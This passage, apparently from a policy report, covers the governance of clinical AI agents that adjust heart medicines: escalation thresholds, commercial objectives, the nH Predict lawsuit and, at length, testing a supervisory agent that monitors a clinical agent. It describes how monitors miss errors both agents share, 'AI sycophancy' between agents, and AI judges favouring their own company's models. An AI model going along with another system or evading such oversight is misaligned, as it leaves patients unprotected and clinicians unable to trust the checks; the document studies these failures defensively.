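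At $84 a review plus the cost of delay, the ceiling's 200 extra reviews cost $19,200 a week and prevent losses of $12,800, a net cost of $6,400. If the true loss from an error (L) were $8,000 instead of $4,000, the same reviews would save $6,400 more than they cost. Since L is so uncertain, paying for the ceiling seems reasonable.

Poor reviewing also raises the threshold. If overworked reviewers caught only 40% of errors, the formula would double the original threshold to 2%, which would mean fewer reviews. If r falls, the clinic should try to improve reviewing before it accepts a higher threshold.

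### Who may set the loss from an error

L is the hardest of the four quantities to measure, and its value depends on whose losses the clinic counts. A finance department might count only what an injury costs the organisation. If that cost were $25,000 per injured patient, L would fall from $4,000 to $500 and the threshold would rise to 8%. The calculation would ignore most of the patient's loss, including pain, disability and lost years of life.

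L should therefore measure harm to the patient, and the people who set it should not be responsible for the budget. A group of clinicians, pharmacists and patient representatives could start by deciding how many reviews are worth doing to catch one serious error. The finance department can supply c, since it knows what clinicians' time costs.

The companies that make the agents shouldn't set L either, because a lower value makes a product look more autonomous. L also shouldn't vary with a patient's income or insurance. If it did, the supervisory agent would send fewer risky changes to a clinician for patients whose harm the organisation counted as less serious.

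### A hospital policy engine

*From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) describes a working example of control settings in software. Its policy engine gives each hospital task a risk tier based on the task's type, its department and whether it has missed the completion time promised in a service-level agreement.

| Task | Tier if on time | Tier if late |
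|---|---|---|
| Triage, giving medicines, or any task in emergency or intensive care | High | Safety-critical |
| Imaging reports and bed assignment | Medium | High |
| Coding, insurance claims and clinical documentation | Medium | Medium |
| Anything else | Low | Low |

Tasks in the high and safety-critical tiers require human oversight, and the engine also flags any late task for escalation. The aim of working quickly thus becomes a safety setting. This makes sense in an emergency department, where delay is dangerous, but a task's tier rises only once it is already late, and compulsory review could then delay it further.

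The engine's default to the low tier is a weakness. If the invented clinic entered its outpatient dose increases as "prescription change", a task type the engine doesn't list, the engine would put them in the low tier, which has no compulsory oversight. A clinic should put any unlisted task in the strictest tier until somebody has classified it.

A separate formula in the framework scores how ill a triage patient is. As published, it subtracts points for fast breathing, so a patient taking 32 breaths a minute scores 1.28 points lower than one taking 16. This may be a misprint, because Dhar and colleagues elsewhere treat more than 20 breaths a minute as an early warning sign. A different label decides whether a clinician must review the case, so the error would only put some very ill patients in the high tier instead of the safety-critical one. Testing the formula on a few obviously sick patients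 would have revealed the error.

The framework's three developers are all executives at Instil-it, a company in Hyderabad, and they tested it mainly on synthetic patient records. They report that it made triage about 14 minutes faster and imaging reports 19 to 20 minutes faster, but not whether the tiers prevented any harmful actions, which is what a health organisation would most need to know.

### Objectives that come with a product or a payment

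A health organisation may acquire objectives built into software it buys. In August 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) launched more than 30 "Agentic Orchestrators", each coordinating a team of voice agents towards an outcome. The orchestrator decides which agent contacts which patient, when, and with what message.

The company markets these products as ways to lower readmissions, improve Star Ratings (Medicare's quality scores for health plans) and retain more members. One product for hospitals and clinics is meant for "leakage reduction", which usually means keeping patients from going to competing providers. Some of its products for drug companies are for sales and product launches.

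Some of these aims match what patients need, but others mainly serve the buyer. A call that prevents a readmission helps both the patient and the buyer. An orchestrator set to improve a quality rating might call the patients closest to meeting the measured target first, while sicker patients who are unlikely to meet it wait. A buyer should ask how the orchestrator ranks patients and whether clinical need overrides the commercial objective.

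Hippocratic AI says its agents don't diagnose or prescribe. It reports more than 250 million patient interactions with no serious harm, and says that clinicians who tested the latest versions found 99.89% of the advice correct. These are the company's own claims, and it doesn't explain in its announcement how it looked for harm after the calls. That matters because if even 0.11% of the interactions contained incorrect advice, about 275,000 patient interactions would have been affected.

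Payers also shape objectives. Ariel Stern, a health economist who advises Atman Health, said in the company's announcement of its advisory board that ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model, ties what providers earn for treating long-term illness to patients meeting their goals instead of to the number of visits. She argued that fixed payments for outcomes, which would benefit Atman, favour autonomous systems because they reward continuous care that is efficient at scale.

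Paying for outcomes could improve control settings. A clinic paid per visit has little financial reason to let an agent adjust medicines between visits, but a clinic paid for controlling blood pressure does have one. The second clinic would also have a reason to prevent errors that put patients in hospital, if those errors cost it the payment.

But the payment could also distort the escalation threshold. If the invented clinic counted $32 of delayed income as part of the cost of each delay, d would rise from $12 to $44 and the threshold from 1% to 2%, even though the delay did no more harm to the patient. The clinic should leave its own income out of both d and L. It should also check whether patients far from their goals get as much attention as patients close to theirs.

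### When cost stands in for need

A reasonable objective can produce an unfair priority order. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2019) examines a well-known failure involving an algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm ranked patients by their predicted health-care costs.

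Sick people usually need more care, so cost seemed a sensible proxy for how sick they were. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately and still rank Black patients too low. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

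After the study, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Most of the problem came from the choice of what to predict, so predicting cost more accurately would not have solved it.

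The invented clinic could make the same mistake if it tried to reduce admissions by telling its clinical agent to contact the patients with the highest predicted hospital bills first. Patients who avoid hospital because they can't afford it would rank lower. To check for this, the clinic could compare how ill patients with the same priority score are across racial groups, income levels and types of insurance.

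### The litigation over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that staff had to treat a forecast as a target. The forecast came from nH Predict, a tool from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital.

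The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The newsletter, which is critical of health insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, managers had turned an estimate into something close to a fixed limit. For a patient projected to need 20 days, the margin would be about five hours, although the target may have applied to an average across patients.

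A health organisation could create the same pressure by expecting reviewers to agree with its clinical agent 98% of the time. The agent's settings would still require a clinician's approval, but the clinician would have a reason not to disagree.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often cite the 90% as the tool's error rate, but patients who appealed may have had stronger cases, so the figure doesn't give the error rate for all denials. An organisation can learn little from appeals when so few patients make them. At those rates, 1,000 denials would produce about two appeals and one or two reversals, even if hundreds of the other denials were wrong.

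The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing alone doesn't prove the tool caused the rise, because the company may have changed other policies too.

The court has allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. These claims depend on UnitedHealth's statement to its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes those decisions, and the court has left that question for later.

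In March 2026, the court ordered the company to disclose documents on the tool's development goals, expected benefits and projected savings, and on whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose performance and pay records for the staff who recommend care, and the records and membership of its AI Review Board. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines.

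The case is still some way from trial. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. On 1 September, its *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October and required both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines, so the later dates may also move. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denies most of the allegations and argues that a class action would be inappropriate.

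Cigna faces a similar suit over automated denials. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that plan members asked a California court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million people.

### Local settings and limits that nobody may alter

ARPA-H gives health systems considerable control over settings. Its original call expects them to define how their clinical agents work, in line with their "unique organizational preferences" and their own scheduling, pharmacy and care-management arrangements. By month 12, each health system must map its clinical resources and workflows and complete an impact assessment that includes risk-reduction plans and the teams accountable for them.

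Local control has practical advantages. A city hospital can require a potassium result from the past three days because patients can get a test nearby. If a rural clinic applied the same limit, patients two hours from a laboratory might never get a dose increase. The clinic could reasonably accept an older result from patients whose kidney function has been stable for months, or arrange testing at home. Local clinicians are also more likely to know which outside laboratories fail to send their results.

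However, an organisation under financial pressure can loosen a setting without its patients finding out. Patients can't easily compare clinics by escalation threshold, and someone in a county without a cardiologist may have no other clinic to choose.

Different settings also make research harder to interpret. ARPA-H plans to use standardised methods in trials across several health systems, but expects each system to adapt the agents to its own needs. If one health system used a 1% threshold and another used 3%, patients could fare differently even though both used the same agents. Researchers should therefore publish each trial's main settings and record when they changed.

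Some limits should apply to every organisation that lets an agent change medicines:

- Symptoms that could signal an emergency always reach a person.
- Nobody may switch off the supervisory agent while the clinical agent can still change medicines.
- The escalation threshold has a ceiling for each kind of medicine change.
- No setting may depend on how much income a patient brings in.
- Neither agent may loosen its own settings.

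Within these limits, each health organisation could choose its own values. Excessive caution also harms patients, so an organisation that wants much stricter settings should have to show that its patients still receive timely dose increases.

Common limits can also be wrong or go out of date. A body that set a potassium limit for every clinic in the country would spread any mistake to all of them, and might take years to correct it. Setting the same basic protections and risk ceilings everywhere, and leaving most drug-specific values to local clinicians, is therefore safer. Each common limit should have a review date and a way for clinicians to challenge it.

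### Approving, recording and reviewing a setting

The invented clinic could use the following procedure for every new or changed setting:

1. **State the objective and a warning measure.** If the aim is fewer escalations, the warning measure could be the number of serious errors that reach patients. The clinic should choose both before it sees any results.
2. **Write the setting precisely.** The entry gives the value, the unit, and the patients and actions it covers. It also states which setting takes priority if two conflict.
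3. **Run it on past cases.** Staff list the proposals that the new setting would have treated differently, and a clinician reads a sample. They also compare the effects on different groups of patients.
4. **Get approval.** A cardiologist, a pharmacist and a patient representative must all agree to any change that could increase risk. Managers can propose the change and explain its cost, but they can't approve it.
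5. **Install it through the gateway.** A technician enters the approved value, and a second person confirms that the software is using it. The previous value stays available in case the clinic needs to restore it.
6. **Review it on a fixed date.** If nobody renews a looser setting by then, the gateway returns to the previous one.

A clinician who sees danger should be able to stop a type of dose increase immediately, and the approval group should review the decision within a week. Nobody should be able to loosen a setting before the group has reviewed the change, even during a staff shortage.

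The record for the clinic's main escalation threshold might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Escalation threshold for medicine changes, version 12 |
| Objective | Catch serious errors without reviewing every change |
| Value | 1%, which is also the ceiling |
| Basis | c = $20, d = $12, r = 0.8, L = $4,000, with the source of each |
| Test on past cases | 300 of 1,000 proposals go to a clinician |
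| Warning measure | Patients waiting more than three days for a dose change |
| Expected savings | 700 fewer reviews a week than with approval of every change |
| Staff incentives | No bonus or target depends on the number of escalations |
| Approval | Names, date and any objections |
| Next review | In three months, or sooner if an input changes |

The savings and incentives entries cover matters on which the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents. A clinic that completes these entries when it chooses a setting can later show why it chose that setting, which could matter if a patient brings a claim. A clinic probably shouldn't make a change if it is reluctant to write down the real reason.

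The clinic must also watch for changes that bypass this procedure. A smaller staffing budget, a higher price for clinicians' time or an update to the risk model can all change which cases reach a clinician. Each week, the clinic should check the highest estimated risk among medicine changes released without review. If the approved threshold is 1% and the log contains a change released at 2.4%, the gateway should require approval for every medicine change until staff find out why.

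## Testing the supervisor before and after release

Careful settings protect patients only if the supervisory agent can tell dangerous proposals from sound ones. Two rates describe how well it does this. Sensitivity is the share of the clinical agent's serious errors that the supervisory agent flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that it flags. A health organisation needs to know both, because a supervisory agent that flagged every action would have perfect sensitivity but would not reduce anyone's workload.

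### The two rates at the invented clinic

Suppose the clinic's supervisory agent has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. A week's proposals would then divide like this:

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Sound changes | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

Clinicians would review 124 flagged changes instead of all 1,000, and 22% of the flags would be correct. Most would be false alarms, even at a 10% false-alarm rate, because sound changes outnumber serious errors by about 32 to one. If the clinical agent improved and made only 10 serious errors a week, the supervisor would flag nine of them along with 99 sound changes, so only 8% of its flags would be correct.

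A supplier can usually improve either rate by changing how much risk triggers a flag, but this makes the other rate worse. The clinic should therefore ask for both rates, measured at the same threshold on the same cases.

### ADVOCATE's targets and evaluator

ARPA-H's original call sets targets for the clinical agent in one table and for the supervisory agent in the next. These are the main ones that concern the quality of care:

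| Agent | Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning | No worse than cardiologists, on synthetic data | No worse than cardiologists, with simulated patients |
| Clinical | Serious errors | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Clinical | Appropriate actions | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Clinical | Appropriate triage | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Clinical | Adapting to patients' preferences | Above 90% | Above 95% |
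| Supervisory | Judging the clinical agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory | Recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory | Measuring how often the clinical agent invents facts | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory | Determining how uncertain an inference is | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory | Determining urgency and the risk of intervening | Above 90% | Above 97% |
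| Supervisory | Judging whether a task went to the right team member | Above 90% | Above 97% |

The supervisory agent's targets include neither sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate. The table also doesn't define "accuracy" or specify how many of the test cases should contain errors, and the result can depend heavily on both.

Suppose an evaluator used the clinic's 1,000 changes and measured the share that the supervisor judged correctly. The supervisor described above would judge 900 correctly, score 90% and fail the Phase 1B target. A program that released every change without checking it would score 97% and pass. If half the test cases contained errors, the same program would score only 50%. Publishing sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately would avoid this problem.

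The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, ARPA-H's evaluator, could still add those measures, since ARPA-H expects it to refine the metrics with the health systems. Each of the laboratory's two studies should take two months. The laboratory will also test the agents on unusual cases to find their limits. The teams can use the laboratory's data in their applications to the FDA.

The rule that stops the health systems from bidding to build either agent also bars them from joining a builder's team as subcontractors. However, ARPA-H allows the health systems' clinicians to advise the builders as independent consultants if the clinicians disclose conflicts of interest.

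The agents' data are less separate, because their developers will train and tune them on records from the health systems that later run the trials. This should help the agents work well there, but a clinic with different laboratories and prescribing habits may get worse results. Such a clinic should run its own tests before relying on ADVOCATE's.

### Planted errors, including omissions

The easiest test to run uses old cases instead of current patients. Clinicians who had no part in building either agent plant serious errors in some of the cases and check which ones the supervisory agent flags. Each case with a planted error should be paired with a correct case that differs in a single fact. The clinic's two spironolactone orders would make a good pair, because only the patients' potassium results differ. A supervisor that flags both orders is probably reacting to the drug rather than the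 potassium result.

Invented errors are often more obvious than real ones, so the clinic should include mistakes that the clinical agent made in earlier tests and report those results separately.

Omissions are harder to plant because there may be no order to alter. Testers can remove a follow-up blood test from a treatment plan, leave a patient on a starting dose for six months despite normal results, or let a report of rapid weight gain go unanswered. A supervisory agent that only checks the clinical agent's proposals will miss the last two, because the clinical agent proposes nothing. To find such omissions, it must also review patients on a schedule and whenever important new data arrive.

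Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the supervisory agent misses a share *m* of serious errors, its chance of catching 300 independent errors in a row is:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

When the miss rate *m* is 1%, the chance of catching all 300 errors is about 5%. Catching all 300 therefore makes a miss rate much above 1% unlikely, but it can't show that the rate is zero. At a 1% miss rate, about 16 serious errors a year would still reach the clinic's patients.

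This calculation works only if the 300 errors are independent. Thirty errors, each reworded ten times, may provide little more evidence than the original 30, and a supervisor that caught all 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. The clinic also learns less about each kind of error than about the whole set. If the set had six kinds of error, with 50 of each, the supervisor could catch all 50 errors of one kind and still have a true miss rate of up to 6% for that kind.

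### Errors that both agents overlook

Planted errors can test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 30 weekly errors happen because one outside laboratory reports potassium only on paper, so neither agent sees its results. The testers built their cases from the EHR and planted no errors of this kind.

The supervisory agent still catches 18 of the other 20 errors but misses all 10 that involve the paper results, so 12 serious errors now reach patients each week instead of three. Its sensitivity in practice is 60%, compared with 90% in the test.

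Multiplying the two agents' failure rates can underestimate how many errors the supervisor will miss. If the clinical agent makes a serious error in 3% of changes and the supervisor missed 10% of errors in testing, the product is 0.3%, or three missed errors in 1,000 changes. That is correct only if the supervisor catches the clinical agent's real errors as often as it caught the test errors. If it misses 40% of the real errors, the figure is 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000.

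ARPA-H requires the two agents' models to be developed independently, partly to prevent "AI sycophancy", in which one system goes along with another's answer. To measure how many errors the agents still share, the clinic can compare the percentage of planted errors the supervisor catches with the percentage it catches of the clinical agent's own mistakes. Catching 90% of the planted errors but 70% of the agent's own mistakes would suggest that the agents share some weaknesses. The comparison is useful only if staff look for mistakes in places neither agent can search, for example by telephoning the laboratory.

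### NOHARM's evidence on omissions and second opinions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured how often medical advice from AI systems could harm patients. The study uses 100 cases based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a doctor asks a specialist for written advice. For each case, three physicians independently rated a list of possible actions by their balance of benefit and harm, with 4,249 actions across all the cases. An AI system made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one.

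The team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. If that proportion held at the invented clinic, which is far from certain, the clinic would have at least 120 omissions a week in addition to the 30 errors among its proposed changes.

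Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI models could improve each other's answers, using a score that reflected both harmful and missing recommendations. Teams that combined models from different companies scored 2.6 percentage points higher than teams in which a model reviewed its own work. This supports using a different company's model for the supervisor, but the gain was small. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and a poorly chosen team could lower the score.

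The reviewing models rewrote or combined written advice and had no clinical orders to block, so the study doesn't provide a sensitivity or false-alarm rate for a supervisory agent. The systems also answered each case in one turn, without searching the patient's record. Some omissions may be less serious than they seem, because the grading software was strict about actions that an answer implied but did not state. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway.

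NOHARM's design offers two lessons for testing a supervisor. The researchers made 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, but they based their margins of error on the 100 originals because results for variants of the same case tended to be similar. They published only 30% of the cases. When they trained a model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the secret ones. This supports keeping most test cases secret from the companies that build the agents.

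### Synthetic and simulated patients

In the next stage, the clinical agent treats invented patients and makes its own mistakes. ADVOCATE's evaluator will use both synthetic patients, which are artificial health records, and simulated patients, played in conversation by people or language models.

In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind that they built at Amazon. A language model plays the patient, using a synthetic record and one of six personalities. For example, a stoic patient plays down symptoms and a confused one forgets details. The agent under test has 15 software tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting prescriptions.

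Ten models handled the same 1,200 scenarios. Their pass rates for triage ranged from 32% to 88%, and many agents carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. The strongest models failed on safety or on carrying out tasks in 1–3% of cases. Their failures included relying on unverified tool results and omitting crisis resources in an emergency.

The triage failures would be hard to catch at a gate that checks only orders. An appointment can have the right doctor, date and patient even though the patient should have gone straight to hospital. The supervisory agent also has to examine the conversation, and tests should include conversations where the only error is that the clinical agent didn't ask a necessary question.

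Clinicians rated almost all of the synthetic records as highly realistic, although the simulated patients sometimes used medical jargon. However, synthetic patients have only the problems that their designers or software give them. For example, if nobody included a laboratory that reports on paper, even thousands of conversations would not reveal that problem.

### How well language models judge safety

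Clinicians can't grade thousands of test conversations, so researchers often have a language model do it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews this method, in which one model scores another system's output for qualities such as accuracy and safety. A supervisory agent that uses a language model has a similar job, so research on these judges gives some idea of how well such an agent might perform.

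AI judges do well on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as extracting diagnoses from other models' answers. When a clinician checked its work, at least 95% of its positive findings were correct, and it had found at least 96% of what it should have.

Physicians had already rated actions for harm, so NOHARM's grading software only had to match advice to those actions. The software agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

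Deciding whether an answer is safe is harder. Vatanparvar and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score each conversation from 1 to 5. The models' scores were within one point of clinicians' scores in 79–93% of cases, depending on the quality being scored. This was similar to or higher than the agreement between clinicians. Agreement within one point is a loose standard, because it can include a 2, which fails, and a 3, which passes, and two people scoring at random would reach it 52% of the time. The models also had the patient's full scenario, including details the clinical agent had to discover by asking.

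A judge can catch every unsafe answer and still be impractical if it also flags too many safe ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano as a judge to identify overconfident answers, which give a definite diagnosis or treatment when important information is missing. Three physicians reviewed a set of answers without knowing which model had written them. They could assess 66, and a majority of the physicians considered six of these unsafe. The judge flagged all six, along with 45% of the safe answers.

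At the invented clinic, a supervisor with those rates would flag all 30 serious errors but also about 437 sound changes, so only 6% of its flags would mark serious errors. The study included only six unsafe answers, too few to establish perfect sensitivity. Its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 61%, and at that rate the supervisor would miss about 12 serious errors a week at the clinic.

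A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was much more lenient. Across 3,534 answers, the two judges agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.19). The clinicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe, and they agreed with Sonnet's rating on all 46.

Another experiment by the same researcher, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), also found AI judges too lenient. It deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, then had four AI judges assess whether the models' answers showed appropriate uncertainty. The judges approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The judges also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model appeared safest.

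Both studies are small, and their only author founded the company that funded the first. In the second, 14 of the 33 shortened messages in the clinicians' sample still contained enough information for an answer, so confidence was not always a mistake. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, so there is no perfect standard for comparison.

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study that found almost no agreement between different models' absolute scores, although each model scored consistently. Replacing a supervisor's model could therefore change which proposals the supervisor flags, even if the threshold stays the same.

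*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites more encouraging work in which judges agreed with people on 68–99% of answers, depending on the safety question. But a high agreement rate can mislead, as ADVOCATE's accuracy target can, because a judge that never objects will usually agree with clinicians when nearly every answer is safe.

The clinic can still use a language model to grade large tests, as long as clinicians check a random sample of its grades. The grading model should come from a different company than the supervisor's model, so that it doesn't favour the supervisor's answers or share its weaknesses.

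### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the supervisor runs on real cases without affecting care. This is the first stage at which it encounters a health system's own missing records, unusual patients and unreliable laboratory connections. Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode deployments as part of ADVOCATE.

The clinic should include eligible patients in the order they arrive, because choosing only those with complete records would make the test too easy. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, also call for representative consecutive patients in studies of diagnostic AI.

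Nobody has marked the errors in advance, and the treating clinician's decision isn't always right, so independent reviewers have to assess the proposals. Four weeks would produce 4,000 proposals, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 667 hours. A quicker plan is to review the 496 or so flagged changes and a random 500 of the rest, which would take about 166 hours.

At 90% sensitivity, the 500 unflagged changes would contain about two serious errors, or about seven if the paper-results problem were present. The clinic could detect the problem from that difference before any patient is at risk, but only if the reviewers request results from outside laboratories. Reviewers who relied on the EHR would miss the same errors as the agents.

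Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the agents had acted. When the clinical agent proposes a dose increase and the clinician decides against it, the patient's next blood test shows the effect of the clinician's treatment. It also can't show whether the gateway can block an order in time, so the clinic should rehearse blocking orders in a test copy of the EHR.

### The randomised trials

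ADVOCATE's randomised trials will compare the agents with usual care on hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from cardiovascular disease and serious adverse events. The health systems must be able to start the trials within the first three months of the 15-month Phase 2, so the trials are unlikely to follow any patient for much more than a year.

This comparison tests both agents together. Better outcomes than under usual care wouldn't show how much the supervisory agent contributed, because a good clinical agent could make up for a poor supervisor. A third group could use the same clinical agent with a clinician approving every change. This would test whether the supervisor can safely replace that approval, but ARPA-H's original call doesn't require a third group.

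The trials may also be too small to detect a rise in missed errors. If one missed error in 50 injures a patient, as in the earlier cost calculation, three missed errors a week would injure about three of the clinic's patients a year, and 12 a week would injure about 12. Heart failure itself causes many admissions, which could easily hide the difference. ARPA-H wants the trials to assess the supervisor as a monitoring tool, and the most direct way to do that would be for clinicians to check a random sample of the actions it released.

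### Watching the number of flags

After release, the clinic needs to notice drift, a gradual change in how well either agent performs. ARPA-H expects the supervisory agent to monitor the clinical agent for drift, but the clinic also has to monitor the supervisor for it.

A control chart is a simple way to start. It plots the number of flags each week against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The clinic expects 124 flags per 1,000 changes, so the standard deviation, a measure of normal week-to-week variation, is roughly:

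√(1,000 × 0.124 × 0.876) ≈ 10.4

Charts of this kind commonly set their limits three standard deviations from the average. Here the limits would be about 93 and 155. If nothing had changed, the count would cross a limit about once in seven years.

More than 155 flags could mean that the clinical agent is making more errors or that the supervisor has become stricter. Fewer than 93 could mean that the supervisor has lost access to important data. Either way, staff would need to examine individual cases to find the cause.

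The chart can be slow to show a serious problem. If the clinical agent's errors doubled to 60 a week, the average would rise to 148 flags a week, but the count would exceed 155 in only about one week in five. The clinic could add an alarm for when the count exceeds 145 in two out of three consecutive weeks. This would detect the change within three weeks about two-thirds of the time, but it would also cause more false alarms.

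Errors that both agents overlook produce no flags. With the paper-results problem, the weekly count of flags falls from 124 to 115 while missed errors rise from 3 to 12. The drop does not look unusual on the chart, and clinicians may be glad to have fewer cases to review.

The clinic can also detect this problem by tracking the data that reach the agents. If an outside laboratory switched from electronic to paper reports, the number of its results arriving each day would fall to zero. Staff could find the cause within days, long before they could see any effect on patients.

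### Auditing released actions

A random audit can find errors that neither agent noticed. Each week, the clinic chooses 50 of the released changes at random, and a clinician checks them. At the original miss rate, three of the 876 released changes are serious errors, so the audit would find 0.17 a week on average (50 × 3 ÷ 876), or about one every six weeks. With the paper-results problem, it would find about one every ten days.

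One or two errors could be chance, so the clinic needs a rule for when to act, such as investigating if the audit finds five or more errors in 12 weeks. At the original miss rate, the audit would find that many about 6% of the time, compared with about 91% if the paper-results problem were present.

During a twelve-week wait, 144 serious errors would reach patients. Auditing 200 changes a week would provide the same evidence in three weeks, but it would take 33 hours of clinicians' time each week instead of eight. The clinic could use the larger audit for the first months after release and after major updates, then reduce it if the results are good.

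These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. Because the EHR can lack important results, the auditor should contact outside laboratories, the pharmacy or the patient for at least part of the sample.

The clinic should also investigate when a patient comes to harm. After every dangerously high potassium result or unplanned admission, staff can check what the agents did and failed to do in the preceding weeks. These investigations can reveal omissions, which an audit of released actions can't find. Any error the supervisor missed should become a new test case.

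### When an update requires retesting

Both ADVOCATE agents are meant to learn from clinicians' feedback, which could create new shared errors. If busy clinicians keep dismissing warnings about old potassium results, the clinical agent may learn that old results are acceptable, and the supervisory agent may learn to stop flagging them. The clinic should therefore collect the feedback, apply it in batches and test each batch as an update, keeping both agents unchanged between tests.

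A small change to an agent's instructions can have a large effect. In the NOHARM study, a prompt asking for complete advice improved the general language models but made the clinical search tools worse. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to check whether they had enough information before answering. On cases where they did, GPT-5.5's rate of correct diagnoses fell by 2 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 58. An AI judge scored those answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a prompt that works with one model clearly needs retesting before a clinic uses it with another.

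The invented clinic could use these rules:

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New language model in either agent | All planted errors, simulated patients and at least four weeks of shadow mode |
| New prompt, or learning from clinicians' feedback | All planted errors and their sound twins |
| New clinical rule or threshold | Cases that the change affects, plus a random sample of others |
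| New EHR version or data connection | Old cases with known results, including missing and delayed ones |
| New medicine, disease or patient group | New planted errors, then shadow mode |
| Urgent security repair | The most dangerous planted errors at once, then the full set within a week |

The supervisor must be tested again even when only the clinical agent is updated, because the updated agent may make mistakes that the supervisor has never encountered. The clinic should also repeat the full test at least once a year, even if neither supplier reports a change, because laboratories, treatment guidelines and patients change too.

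Staff should compare the old and new versions of the supervisor case by case. Suppose the old version caught 270 of 300 planted errors and the new one catches 273. The new version may catch 15 errors that the old one missed, but miss 12 that the old one caught. If those 12 all involve outdated potassium results, the new version could be more dangerous despite its higher score.

The clinic should set the pass marks before it runs the test. It could require at least 90% sensitivity, a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and no new misses among potentially fatal errors. The clinic would need to run the same tests even if the FDA had qualified the supervisory agent, because national approval can't show whether an update works with the clinic's own laboratories and records.

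If an update fails its tests, the clinic should keep the previous version. That may be impossible if the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, so the notice period for model changes must leave time to test the replacement. If the clinic has no supervisor that has passed its tests when the old model is withdrawn, clinicians should approve every medicine change until one passes.

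## Organising human review that can catch errors

Clinicians decide what happens to the changes a supervisory agent flags, and they are the last check on the ones it releases. How many errors they catch depends on how many cases they have to read, what they can see about each one and what they are allowed to do about it.

### Approving, reviewing and overseeing

"Human in the loop" can mean that a clinician approves every action, reviews only the flagged ones, or oversees the whole system without deciding individual cases.

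| Form of oversight | What the person must know | Time needed | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | The patient's current condition and how to treat it | A few minutes per action, before it takes effect | Approve, change or reject the action |
| Reviewing flagged actions | The same, plus the reason for the flag | A few minutes per flag, before its deadline | Also overrule the supervisory agent and contact the patient |
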